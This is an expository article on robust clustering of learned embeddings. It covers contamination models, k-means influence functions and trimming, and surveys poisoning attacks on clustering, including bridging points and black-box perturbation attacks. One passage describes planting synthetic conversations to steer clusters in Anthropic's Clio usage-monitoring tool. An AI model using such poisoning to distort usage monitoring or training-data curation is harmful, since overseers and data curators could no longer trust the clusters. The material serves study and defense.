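# Robust clustering of learned representations under contamination and data poisoning

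## Learned representations and how they are clustered

Clustering divides a collection of objects into groups whose members resemble one another more than they resemble the rest, with no labels to fix the groups in advance. For texts, images and recordings, the usual practice is now to run each object through a trained model that turns it into a long list of numbers, and then to cluster the lists. Large collections usually contain some data that belongs to none of the groups one hopes to find. Such data is called contamination, and contamination that somebody has added or altered on purpose is called poisoning. Even a small share can pull the centre of a group away from its members, merge two real groups, or produce a group that corresponds to nothing. Robust clustering is the study, within statistics and computer science, of how to measure and limit this damage.

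### Encoders and embeddings

The trained model is called an encoder, and the vector it assigns to an input is the input's embedding. The dimension d of an embedding is the number of values in it, usually several hundred to several thousand. Google's encoder *Gemini Embedding 2* returns 3,072 values by default. Its documentation (Google Cloud, *Gemini Embedding 2*) describes a single space shared by text, images, audio and video, so a written description can retrieve a picture. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) raised the dimension of Meta's largest image encoder from 1,536 to 4,096. The individual values seldom mean anything on their own, so embeddings are compared by the distance between them, which is small when the inputs are alike.

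Distance tracks likeness because training makes it do so. In contrastive learning, a common way to train encoders, each input x comes with a partner y that ought to count as similar, such as a second crop of the same photograph, or the caption that belongs to it. Write f(x) for the embedding of x, scaled to length 1, and let z₁, …, z_M be M other inputs picked at random. Training lowers the average of

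−log [ exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) / ( exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(f(x)·f(zⱼ)/τ) ) ],

where the dot product f(x)·f(y) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply differences in angle count. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when x lies much nearer to its partner than to any of the strangers.

In *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, Wang and Isola (2020) proved that as M grows, this loss minus log M approaches the sum of two terms. The first is smallest when partners have identical embeddings. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, if the encoder can achieve this. The loss is therefore only partly good for clustering, because an encoder that perfectly minimized the second term would leave no gaps between groups for an algorithm to find. DINOv3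 uses a different training loss, but Siméoni and colleagues also add a term that encourages the embeddings in a batch to spread out. Embeddings often form well-separated clusters, but the training objective does not guarantee this.

In contrastive learning, what counts as "similar" depends on how each item's partners are made. *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss* (Whiteley, 2026) compares two randomised searches over unseen data. One favours items whose embeddings lie close to the query's, and the other, an ideal search, favours items that the partner-making procedure would be likely to produce from the query. The contrastive loss differs from a standard measure of mismatch between these searches by an amount of order 1/M. So an encoder whose partners are crops and recoloured copies learns to ignore framing and colour, and one whose partners are sentences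 with synonyms swapped in learns to ignore word choice. The embeddings capture similarity of meaning, in the everyday sense, if the pairing was a good proxy for it.

Many encoders scale every embedding to length 1, which places them all on the surface of a sphere. During training this closes a loophole. Without the constraint, as Wang and Isola note, merely lengthening all the vectors would make the fraction above as sharp as one likes; they also cite evidence that vectors of fixed length make training more stable. After training it simplifies the geometry, because for unit vectors u and v

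‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v,

and ranking neighbours by distance therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cosine, a point that OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* makes about the company's own embeddings. The formula also shows that no two unit vectors are more than 2 apart. Much of classical robust statistics concerns stray points that may lie arbitrarily far away, and once an encoder has normalised its output such points cannot occur. They can still lie in the wrong direction.

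### The k-means method

A partition of n points puts each point in exactly one group. The most common way to find a partition of embeddings is k-means, which chooses k centres c₁, …, c_k, vectors of the same dimension as the data, so as to minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²,

the sum over all points of the squared distance to the nearest centre. Each centre then defines a group, namely the points that are nearer to it than to any other centre.

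Finding the best centres exactly is out of reach for most large problems, and in practice people use a procedure that carries the name of Stuart Lloyd, whose *Least squares quantization in PCM* appeared in 1982. Lloyd's algorithm starts from some guess at the centres and repeats two steps. It assigns every point to its nearest centre; then it moves each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. The first step cannot raise the objective, since no point ends up further from its centre than before. That the second cannot raise it either follows from an identity for any group of m points with mean x̄:

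Σ‖xᵢ − c‖² = Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² + m‖c − x̄‖².

The right-hand side is smallest at c = x̄. The objective never increases and there are only finitely many partitions, so the algorithm eventually stops if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, though not always at the best partition. Poor initialization can lead to a poor result, and high dimensionality causes other failures.

K-means is sensitive to contamination because it minimises squared distances. A point ten units from its centre adds as much to the objective as a hundred points at one unit, so the minimisation will move a centre a long way to bring it closer to such a point. Minimising squared distances also makes each centre the plain average of its assigned points, which gives a stray point the same weight as a genuine one.

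When embeddings have unit length, the centre of a group, its mean x̄, lies inside the unit sphere, and the average squared distance from the group to x̄ is 1 − ‖x̄‖². The centre has length close to 1 when the group is tight and lies nearer the origin when the group is diffuse.

Many of the theorems about clustering concern data from a Gaussian mixture. This is a probability model in which each point first falls into one of k components, component j with probability πⱼ, and then follows a normal distribution with that component's mean μⱼ and covariance matrix Σⱼ. The density is

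p(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ).

Fitting a Gaussian mixture model gives each point a probability of belonging to each component, rather than assigning it to just one. The fit reduces to k-means if all components have equal weight and the same spherical covariance, and each point is assigned entirely to its most likely component. Mixtures are useful for theory and simulation because they have true groups, so one can check whether a method recovers them. Unit-length embeddings cannot follow the model exactly, because a normal distribution is not confined to a sphere, so guarantees proved for mixtures apply to these embeddings only as far as the approximation holds.

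### Comparing two partitions

To judge a clustering against known groups one needs a score that ignores the numbering of the groups, which is arbitrary. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) achieves this by counting pairs of points. Let N = n(n − 1)/2 be the number of pairs, A the number that share a group in the first partition, B the number that share a group in the second, and S the number that do so in both. If one shuffled the points at random while keeping the group sizes, S would average AB/N. The index rescales S so that this chance level becomes 0 and perfect agreement becomes 1:

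ARI = (S − AB/N) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/N).

Suppose that 100 points form two true groups of 50. A clustering that moves five points from one group into the other has an adjusted Rand index of 0.81. A clustering that isolates one point and puts the other 99 together scores exactly 0, even though it correctly joins or separates 2,451 of the 4,950 pairs. When the data are contaminated, the evaluator must also decide whether to include the stray points in the score, since they belong to no true group.

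*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) measures accuracy rather than the ARI, which is possible because Anthropic's system for grouping conversations also names its clusters. In a test on 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, the system put 94% in the right high-level category, against 5% for random guessing. The test covers every step from transcript to named category, so it does not isolate the clustering step, and the transcripts contained no planted material.

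### What depends on the clusters

Distorted clusters matter because people use them to make decisions, such as which data to train on. To choose training images for DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues took about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, embedded them with the earlier DINOv2, and ran k-means in five levels, from 200 million small clusters at the bottom to 25,000 at the top. They then drew a balanced sample of 1,689 million images from across the hierarchy. A false cluster would receive a share of this sample, and two real clusters that had been merged would probably lose some of theirs. In a shortened training run, a model trained on data selected by clustering scored 85.2 on the Paris image-retrieval benchmark, against 63.3 for unselected data, but did slightly worse on one ImageNet test (79.4 against 80.1). Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation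 for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that automated curation at this scale, including the pipeline behind DINOv2, is open to poisoning in several ways because it relies on large volumes of unvetted outside data.

Clio, built by Tamkin and colleagues, summarises what people use an AI assistant for. A model condenses each conversation to a short description, an encoder embeds the descriptions, k-means groups them, and another model call gives each group a title and a summary. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), its own teams apply the tool to millions of conversations, and three outside research groups have each used it to study roughly 250,000. Nobody reads the conversations in these studies, so readers of the results must rely almost entirely on the clusters. In the *Appendix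 to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that someone might plant conversations to inflate a topic's apparent size or create a cluster, but considers this impractical, partly because random sampling would have to select the planted conversations from a very large volume of traffic. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, dispute that judgement, having steered clusters in a local copy of Clio with synthetic target chats.

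Embeddings are also used to screen training data for poisoned examples. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that filters on a model's internal representations work against many of the simpler attacks.

### A running example

The effect of contamination is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose half the data is spread evenly over [−2, −1] and the other half over [1, 2], with k = 2. The best centres are the midpoints of the two intervals, −1.5 and 1.5, and the average squared distance from a point to its centre is 1/12, or about 0.08. A single centre at 0 would raise that average to 2.33.

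Lloyd's algorithm finds this answer quickly, even from a bad start. If both centres start in the right-hand interval, at 1 and 2, the boundary between them is 1.5. The first centre receives the whole left-hand interval and half of the right-hand one, so it moves to their mean, about −0.58. The second centre moves to 1.75. The new boundary, about 0.58, lies in the empty gap, so the next round moves the centres to −1.5 and 1.5, where they stay. Every start that gives both centres some data reaches this answer within two rounds. Failures under contamination are therefore not caused by a poor start on the clean data.

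Now suppose that 1% of the data lies at a single point x and the other 99% is spread over the two intervals as before. The contaminated share of the data is then ε = 0.01. The point x may lie inside one of the intervals, in the gap, or far to the right, and we want to know how the two centres respond as it moves. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and often a fixed length, so the example exaggerates how far away x can be and omits anything that depends on direction.

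Robust statistics is the study of estimates that remain roughly right when a small part of the data breaks the assumptions behind them. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a median of 3. Adding the number 1,000 raises the mean to about 169 but the median only to 3.5. A statistician who knew that 1,000 was an error would delete it, but with millions of points in hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows which ones to delete, so robust methods aim to work without that knowledge. Researchers also want to know how far a given share of contamination can move the answer, whether the harm levels off as the contamination moves further out, and how much precision a robust method loses on clean data. These problems are harder for clustering than for a single average. The centres depend on which points belong to each group, and membership depends on the centres, so a stray point can shift a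 centre both directly and by moving other points across the boundary. A tight bunch of planted points may also be impossible to distinguish from a small genuine group by distances alone.

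## Kinds of contamination, from stray points to deliberate poisoning

The running example puts 1% of the data at a point x without explaining how it got there. A theorem about robustness must specify how much of the data is bad and whether the person or process that produced it could see the rest. Researchers usually describe these assumptions as the powers of an imaginary adversary, even when the likely cause is a faulty scraper or a file copied a thousand times. A guarantee that holds against the adversary's worst choice also holds against an accident of the same size.

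### Models of contaminated data

In the table, P is the distribution of the genuine data. In every row the adversary may know P and the clustering method.

| Model | Does the adversary see the sample? | What the adversary may change |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | No | Chooses a distribution Q; each point comes from Q with probability ε |
| Total variation | No | Swaps P for any distribution within distance ε of it |
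| Added points | Yes, in the worst case | Adds m points anywhere and leaves the genuine ones alone |
| Strong contamination | Yes | Replaces up to εn of the n points with any others |
| Small shifts | Yes, in the worst case | Moves every point, by at most ρ on average |

Peter Huber introduced his model in 1964. It draws every point independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ.

In Huber's model, the number of bad points is random and only its expectation equals εn, as *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the number will usually fall between 80 and 120. A situation close to this model arises when a person sends planted conversations to a service whose operator later clusters a random sample of the traffic. The sender determines the contaminating distribution Q by choosing what to plant, but cannot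 see which genuine conversations the operator will draw. Sampling lowers the number of planted conversations that get clustered but leaves their expected share unchanged.

Huber's adversary can only add points, but one who may move P by ε in total variation distance can also remove some of the genuine data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The ability to remove data makes the model strictly stronger than Huber's, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. Their survey mostly uses strong contamination, in which the adversary inspects the finished sample before replacing part of it; *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls such an adversary adaptive. The remaining points are no longer independent, since the adversary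 may have looked at the whole sample when choosing which to keep. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes this and adds that, for large n, a strong adversary can imitate Huber's by corrupting a share of the points only slightly above ε. A theorem for strong contamination therefore also covers Huber's model, at almost the same ε. *Robustly Learning Mixtures of k Arbitrary Gaussians* (2020) states the same models for Gaussian mixtures, the case closest to clustering.

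An adversary's power to delete points matters more for clustering than for estimating a single mean. An adversary who can replace points can remove every member of a genuine group that holds less than a fraction ε of the data, and no method can then recover that group. If the adversary can only add points, all the original points remain, so one can compare how a method groups them with and without the additions.

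Under a fixed ε, more data does not remove the error. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why with two normal distributions P₁ and P₂ whose means lie close together. The adversary can choose Q₁ and Q₂ so that

(1 − ε)P₁ + εQ₁ = (1 − ε)P₂ + εQ₂,

and then the data look the same whichever distribution is the true one. For ε = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1, this works for means up to about 0.025 apart, so any estimate can be wrong by half that distance however large n is. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" on this ground. The pessimism seems right for poisoning, where an attacker may keep up the same share as the collection grows. Accidental errors will rarely fall into the worst pattern.

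Total variation suits gross errors (*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, 2024). For data in which every value is slightly off, *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Shifts of average size ρ move the overall mean by at most ρ, so estimating one mean stays easy. Clustering is less protected because this limit applies only to the average. An adversary can leave 99% of the points alone and move the other 1% by 100ρ, perhaps across the gap between two groups. More ordinary small shifts come from rounding, as when someone stores embeddings at lower precision. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, allow arbitrary changes to a share ε of the points and small shifts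 to all the rest. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) proves that the small shifts weaken the regularity condition behind robust estimates of a mean by an amount of order ρ, which does not grow with d.

### How contamination reaches the embeddings

All these models describe the vectors that reach the clustering step, but when those vectors are embeddings, an attacker usually acts earlier. Someone who posts images or sends messages controls inputs, which a clean encoder then turns into vectors. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio this way, using planted chats. Someone with write access to the database that holds the embeddings can alter the vectors directly. An attacker who plants examples in the encoder's training data can change the encoder, which also changes the embeddings of inputs that nobody has touched. In that case, the contaminated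 share of the training data is a poor guide to the contaminated share of the embeddings.

An attacker with direct access to the vectors can place points anywhere, but one who controls only the inputs can produce a vector only if some input has that embedding. Texts of limited length and images with 256 levels per colour are finite in number, so their embeddings cannot fill the sphere, but there are so many that other obstacles matter more in practice. The encoder may leave whole regions of the sphere almost empty. Even when a suitable input exists, the attacker has to find it, which *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) calls the inverse feature-mapping problem. The input must often serve another purpose too, such as passing for a real chat or running as malware.

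Scaling the embeddings to length 1 restricts even an attacker with direct access, provided that the system checks or restores the length. Let m be the mean of a group of unit vectors, so that ‖m‖ ≤ 1. If planted vectors at x come to make up a share ε of the group, the mean moves to (1 − ε)m + εx, a distance of

ε‖x − m‖ ≤ 2ε.

A planted share of 1% can move the mean by at most 0.02. The protection is partial because the bound depends on the planted share of the group. A hundred planted vectors among 10,000 are 1% of the data, but they are half of a group with only a hundred genuine members. The bound also assumes that the group's membership is fixed, and the early attacks on clustering tried to change it.

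### Bridges between clusters

Biggio and colleagues credit Dutrisac and Skillicorn with the first such attacks, in 2008. One hid points just outside the border of an existing cluster, and another merged two clusters by placing points between them. Biggio and colleagues generalized these ideas into a framework that describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be to disrupt the whole clustering, or to move particular items into a chosen cluster while changing little else. The attacker may know the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. In their experiments, the attacker knew all four.

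They attacked single-linkage clustering, which was common in security tools. It starts with every point in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest, until the remaining distances exceed a cutoff. In the running example, the gap between the intervals is 2 wide, so a cutoff of 1.2 gives two clusters. Adding one point at 0 merges them, because it lies within 1 of both intervals. A row of m evenly spaced points divides a gap of width g into steps of g/(m + 1), so the number of points the attacker needs depends on the gap and the cutoff. It stays the same if the two groups grow from a hundred points to ten million. A single point at 0 would barely move the centres in k-means, because each centre is an average over its whole group.

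The attack adds one point at a time. Cutting the tree of merges into k clusters breaks k − 1 links, and the midpoint of each broken link is a candidate. The most thorough version clusters the data again with each candidate and keeps the one that splits or joins the most pairs of genuine points. Two faster versions estimate this effect without clustering again. After each addition, Biggio and colleagues had the algorithm use the number of clusters that gave the result closest to the clean clustering. No real user could do that, so the figures understate the damage these points would do in practice.

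The table gives averages over five runs. The last two columns give the number of final clusters that the worst-hit original cluster is split across, first when points are planted at random and then under one of the less demanding bridging attacks.

| Data | Genuine points | Planted points | Random | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy data | 80 | 20 (20%) | 1.15 | 3.85 |
| Malware, six traffic features | 475 | 25 (5%) | 1.00 | 2.76 |
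| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s, 784 pixel values | 990 | 10 (1%) | 1.00 | 33.9 |

Despite the high dimension of the digits, planting 0.2% designed contamination, or about two images, was enough to raise the number of clusters from 3 to the permitted maximum of 100. Random points had no such effect, because in high dimension each one became its own cluster.

The attack was meant to join clusters, but it broke the digit clusters into almost pure fragments, probably because of the generous rule for choosing the number of clusters. Once a bridge links the 0s to the 6s, only a much smaller cutoff keeps them apart, and that cutoff also splits the clusters of genuine digits.

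In a second experiment, which tested concealment, Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that they would join the 6s. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack succeeded when each image could move a distance of roughly 3 to 4, and the altered images still looked much like 3s. Larger changes worked less well because some of the altered images had served as bridges for the others, and moving them closer to the 6s broke the link.

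Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, repeated the bridging attack under tighter constraints. They attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that records which system events a program triggers as a vector scaled to length 1. The attacker could only add events to existing malware, which kept the malware working but often made the ideal midpoint unattainable. A midpoint does exist in the simplest case, where two programs have vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and are 1.41 apart. A program that triggers both events has the vector (0.71, 0.71), which is 0.77 from each. With dozens of events, the best available vector may be further from both programs than they are from each other.

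The attack still worked on Malheur's original data. Adding 2% planted programs cut the number of clusters from 40 to 5, and adding 5% left a single cluster. The clusters merged instead of fragmenting, probably because the researchers had calibrated the cutoff beforehand on separate data. On a second, newer collection the attack stalled because the planted programs lay too far from the clusters on either side and formed their own. The 2014 paper suggests that the newer data offered fewer features to manipulate, though the difference was small (78 against 85). The study used hand-built vectors, so it is evidence about fixed length and limited reach but not about learned embeddings.

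### Attacks that move existing points

Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020), in *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, assumed an attacker with less knowledge of the algorithm than in earlier work. This attacker holds the data and can submit altered versions for clustering, but does not know which algorithm is running. The attacker changes existing items rather than adding new ones, and can change each value by at most a set bound. A genetic algorithm searches for the changes by recombining and mutating a pool of candidate alterations, favouring those that most reduce the agreement between the clean and the altered clustering. Each run used 110 queries.

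Agreement fell as the permitted noise grew, for k-means and the other methods tested, on photographs of clothing, CIFAR-10 images and newsgroup posts. In the clothing test, the attacker altered up to 60% of the cluster under attack. Noise computed on one sample of clothing images also damaged the clustering of a second sample that the attacker had not seen. In a separate test on handwritten 2s and 3s, altering a single image put 12 images in the wrong cluster, compared with 2 for an earlier attack.

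For CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues clustered embeddings from the image encoder ResNet50 and altered those embeddings directly. They then reconstructed matching images to show what the changes might look like. Their results therefore show the damage an attacker could do by altering embeddings directly. An attacker who can only upload images might do less.

*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of attack much faster. For each candidate, it updates only the altered points in a quick approximation of the target algorithm, rather than clustering the whole collection again. With 1% of the points altered, it ran about 27 times faster on handwritten digits and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10. The paper describes Sonic as a black-box attack but assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm. The main target was HDBSCAN*, which links points through dense regions and labels isolated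 points as noise.

Villani and colleagues also tested whether noise designed for HDBSCAN* would damage other algorithms. They measured agreement with the clean clustering by adjusted mutual information, which has the same scale as the adjusted Rand index. Altering 1% of the digit images reduced the score to 0.15 for HDBSCAN* and 0.04 for single linkage. Three other hierarchical methods, complete linkage, average linkage and Ward's method, stayed at 0.99 or above. Complete linkage compares clusters by the distance between their farthest members, while Ward's method merges clusters to keep the sum of squared distances low. A larger attack, on 10% of a set of newsgroup posts, left HDBSCAN* at 0.49, average linkage at 0.63 and Ward's method at 0.93. The vectors in that test came from a sentence encoder and were reduced to 150 values each, and the attack again altered them directly.

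Ward's method and k-means share an objective, so these results suggest that k-means would also withstand noise designed to form bridges. They do not show that it would withstand noise designed against k-means itself, and when Cinà and colleagues aimed their attack at k-means and Ward's method, it damaged the clusterings from both.

### When a group of outliers is a cluster

In all these experiments, somebody knew which points were planted. Without that knowledge, it can be unclear whether a method has failed. If 1% of the points in the running example are placed at x = 20, the best k-means solution with k = 2 puts one centre at 20 and the other at 0, merging the two intervals. People usually conclude that a few outliers have ruined the clustering.

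Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, questions this verdict, focusing mainly on Gaussian mixtures. A tight group far from everything else is a cluster by most ordinary standards, and if only two clusters are allowed, it may be right to merge the two groups that lie comparatively close together. With k = 3, each group gets its own centre, at −1.5, 1.5 and 20, but it is still unclear whether the group at 20 is a real cluster or contamination.

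Hennig knows of no formal definition that separates a group of outliers from a cluster. Distance from the other data is not enough, because users also want clusters to be well separated. Defining outliers as points in sparse regions would include the members of a genuine but widely scattered group. A test of whether a group follows a normal distribution has little power when the group is small, and real clusters are never exactly normal. Giving every stray point its own cluster protects the other clusters but may leave the user with many meaningless ones.

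No method can reliably tell a genuine group from a planted one using only the distances between embeddings. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 conversation embeddings form a tight group. They might come from a hundred people asking about software released last week, or from one person who submitted a hundred variations on a single question to make the topic look popular. The embeddings could be identical in both cases, so a method that receives only the embeddings must return the same answer for both. If the user wants to keep the first group and discard the second, that answer will be wrong in one of the cases. Account records or timestamps, which the embeddings don't include, might tell the cases apart.

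Hennig replies that the user has to supply the information missing from the data. Someone measuring public interest would discard the hundred variations, while someone looking for coordinated abuse would want to find them. Hennig considers the minimum cluster size one of the easier decisions to interpret. A minimum of 2% would classify the group of 100 as noise, whether it was planted or genuine, and an attacker who knew the minimum could try to plant more. Extreme robustness is unwelcome in some applications because a method that is guaranteed to resist any distant group below a given share of the data must also disregard real clusters of that size. In Hennig's view, software that appears to need no such decision has one built in.

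This ambiguity also affects scoring. Hennig observes that measures such as the adjusted Rand index either leave out noise points or treat them as one more cluster, though a point labelled as noise in one result ought to match only noise in the other. To avoid a similar problem with HDBSCAN*, Villani and colleagues gave each noise point its own label. Otherwise, if an attack turned many members of one cluster into noise, the score would still count them as grouped together.

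## Influence functions for cluster centres

Whether a distant group counts as contamination depends on what the user wants, but we can calculate how far it moves the centres. The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968, measures this effect in the simplest case, where a very small share of the data sits at one point x.

Let T(P) be the estimate that a method computes from the distribution P, for example its mean or one of its cluster centres. Write Δₓ for the distribution that puts everything at x. Mixing in a share ε of it gives (1 − ε)P + εΔₓ, which is Huber's model with all the contamination in one place. The influence function is the derivative of the estimate with respect to ε at ε = 0:

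IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ T((1 − ε)P + εΔₓ) − T(P) ] / ε.

For small ε, the contamination moves the estimate by about ε · IF(x). The gross-error sensitivity is the largest size of IF(x) over all x. If it is infinite, a small fixed share of contamination can shift the estimate more and more as the contamination moves further out, at least where the derivative approximates the shift well.

Replacing a share ε of P with points at x changes the mean from m to (1 − ε)m + εx, so the mean's influence function is x − m and its gross-error sensitivity is infinite. For data spread evenly over [1, 2], planting a share ε at any x above 1.5, even at 1,000, moves the median right by about ε/2. The median's gross-error sensitivity is therefore 1/2 for these data.

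### Deriving the influence on k-means centres

A centre's cell is the region closer to it than to any other centre. The derivation must include both the direct effect of planted points on the centre of their cell and the effect of genuine points that change cells when the boundary moves.

Take two clusters on a line, with centres c₁ < c₂ a distance D apart and the boundary b halfway between them. Let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of the data in the two cells and p(b) the density of the data at the boundary. Suppose that x lies in the right-hand cell. Because c₂ is the mean of that cell,

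(1 − ε) ∫ (y − c₂) p(y) dy + ε(x − c₂) = 0,

where the integral runs over the genuine data to the right of b. Now let ε grow from zero, and write I₁ and I₂ for the rates at which the two centres move. Three changes have to cancel:

- The planted points add x − c₂ per unit of ε.
- The movement of the centre itself contributes −w₂I₂, since every genuine point in the cell is now that much further to its left.
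- The boundary moves at the rate (I₁ + I₂)/2. If it moves right, the cell loses points that lay D/2 to the left of c₂, which raises the integral by h(I₁ + I₂), where h = D · p(b)/4.

The factor 1 − ε has no effect at this order because the integral it multiplies starts at zero. The left-hand cell contains no planted points, but it gains the points that the other cell loses. This gives two equations,

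w₂I₂ = (x − c₂) + h(I₁ + I₂),
w₁I₁ = h(I₁ + I₂),

with the solution

I₂ = (x − c₂)(w₁ − h)/(w₁w₂ − h),  I₁ = (x − c₂)h/(w₁w₂ − h).

If no data lies near the boundary, then h = 0, the left-hand centre does not move, and I₂ = (x − c₂)/w₂. This is the influence function of a mean, multiplied by 1/w₂ because the planted points make up a larger share of their cell than of the whole data.

The running example is such a case, with centres at −1.5 and 1.5 and the boundary at 0, in the middle of the empty gap. The influence on the right-hand centre of a point x > 0 is therefore 2(x − 1.5). With 1% of the data at x = 11.5, this predicts a shift of 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The exact shift is

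ε(x − c₂) / ((1 − ε)w₂ + ε) = 0.1/0.505 = 0.198.

The small discrepancy arises because the derivative ignores the weight that the planted points add to the cell. A point in the gap also has influence. At x = 0.1 it pulls the right-hand centre left at a rate of 2.8 and does not move the left-hand centre, while at x = −0.1 it does the reverse, so the influence function jumps at the boundary.

If the data instead fills the gap and is spread evenly over [−2, 2], the best centres are −1 and 1, and h = 1/8. A planted point x on the right then moves both centres, the right-hand one at a rate of 3(x − 1) and the left-hand one at a rate of x − 1. The next table gives the results of the same formulas for equal mixtures of two normal groups with standard deviation 1, in multiples of x − c₂.

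| Data | Influence on the right-hand centre | Influence on the left-hand centre |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (empty gap) | 2 | 0 |
| Normal groups, means 5 apart | 2.10 | 0.10 |
| Normal groups, means 3 apart | 2.68 | 0.68 |
| Even spread over [−2, 2] | 3 | 1 |
| Normal groups, means 1 apart | 3.71 | 1.71 |

The more the groups overlap, the more the boundary's movement amplifies the direct pull. When h is close to w₁w₂, the data hardly determines where the boundary should be, and the influence grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero, even for a nearby x.

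*Robustness properties of k means and trimmed k means* (García-Escudero and Gordaliza, 1999) derives the influence functions for two clusters on a line. *Classification performance resulting from a 2-means* (Ruwet and Haesbroeck, 2011) writes them in the general form M⁻¹ω(x), where ω(x) lists the direct pulls and the matrix M depends only on P. In d dimensions the boundary is a hyperplane that can tilt as well as shift, so M contains integrals of the density over the whole boundary. A standard formula for estimates defined by an equation, which Bayraktar and Lai (2019) use in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multivariate Robust Estimation*, would omit these integrals. It obtains M by averaging the derivative of each point's pull, which assumes that the pull varies continuously, but in k-means a point's pull switches from one centre to the other at the boundary.

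For embeddings of length 1, the direct pull has length at most 2, so the influence on a centre is bounded as long as M is invertible. Like the earlier bound on a group's mean, this bound gives small clusters only weak protection. Clusters at the lowest level of the DINOv3 curation held about 85 images on average. If the embeddings have length 1 and memberships stay fixed, one planted image can move the centre of a cluster this size by up to 2/86, or about 0.02, and ten can move it by up to about 0.2.

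### Jumps that the derivative misses

If the 1% of planted data is at x = 20 instead, the formula predicts that the right-hand centre will move by 0.37, to 1.87. But the best solution, as noted earlier, merges the two intervals.

The prediction is accurate for a solution that is no longer optimal. Lloyd's algorithm, started from the clean centres, does stop with its right-hand centre at 1.87, but giving the planted points their own centre now achieves a lower k-means objective. For x = 20, this change happens when ε passes about 0.66%. Below that share, the two intervals keep their own centres and the formula works well. A derivative at ε = 0 describes how the current solution responds to a vanishingly small share of contamination, and it contains no information about a different solution that becomes optimal at a larger share. A separate measure, the breakdown point, gives the share at which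 clusters merge or disappear.

The same gap explains a result that García-Escudero and Gordaliza call surprising. They showed that a single point, placed far enough out, can break the version of k-means that Ruwet and Haesbroeck call 2-medoids, which has k = 2 and uses the distance instead of the squared distance. On a line, each centre is then the median of its cell. This version is less sensitive than k-means because the slope of its penalty is bounded, which limits a point's direct pull on its centre and so bounds the influence function. In the running example, the influence function equals 1 for every x above 1.5, and 1% of planted data moves the right-hand centre by about 0.01 until x passes about 125. Beyond that, the total penalty is again lower when the planted points get their own centre and the intervals merge. A bounded pull protects an estimate of one centre, such as an ordinary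 median, against a distant point, but it doesn't protect an estimate of two or more, because one centre can move to the distant point while the others cover the rest of the data.

### Trimmed k-means and TCLUST

García-Escudero and Gordaliza compared the influence functions and breakdown points of these methods with those of trimmed k-means, which leaves a share α of the points out of the fit. They found trimming superior.

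The effect of trimming on influence has a simple explanation. Suppose that x is far from every centre and ε is much smaller than α, so that the method discards the planted points. They use up part of the trimming allowance, and the method must keep slightly more of the genuine data to make up the required share 1 − α. The result is exactly what the method would return on clean data at the lower trimming level

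α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε).

With α = 5% and ε = 1%, α′ is about 4.04%. The position of x does not appear in the formula, so every sufficiently distant point has the same influence. Retained points still pull on a centre, but the finite radius of the retained region limits the pull. An attacker who wants to move a centre gradually should therefore place points just inside that region, where they look like unusual members of a real cluster.

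TCLUST also trims, and it allows clusters to differ in shape, spread and size. Ruwet, García-Escudero and colleagues (2012) found in *The influence function of the TCLUST robust clustering procedure* that its robustness is close to that of trimmed k-means. The argument about α′ also applies to TCLUST, since distant points drop out of its fit in the same way. For both methods, the argument depends on ε being small, because once the contamination exceeds α, the method has to keep some of it.

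### When contamination lowers the error rate

A centre can move without putting any point in the wrong cluster, so its influence function is an incomplete measure of harm. In *Impact of contamination on training and test error rates in statistical clustering*, Ruwet and Haesbroeck studied the share of misplaced points for one-dimensional data from two known groups. The test error rate is the share of fresh, clean data misplaced by centres fitted to contaminated data. The training error rate is the share misplaced in the contaminated data itself, including the planted points. Contamination can lower the training error rate even under ideal conditions, when the groups are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread.

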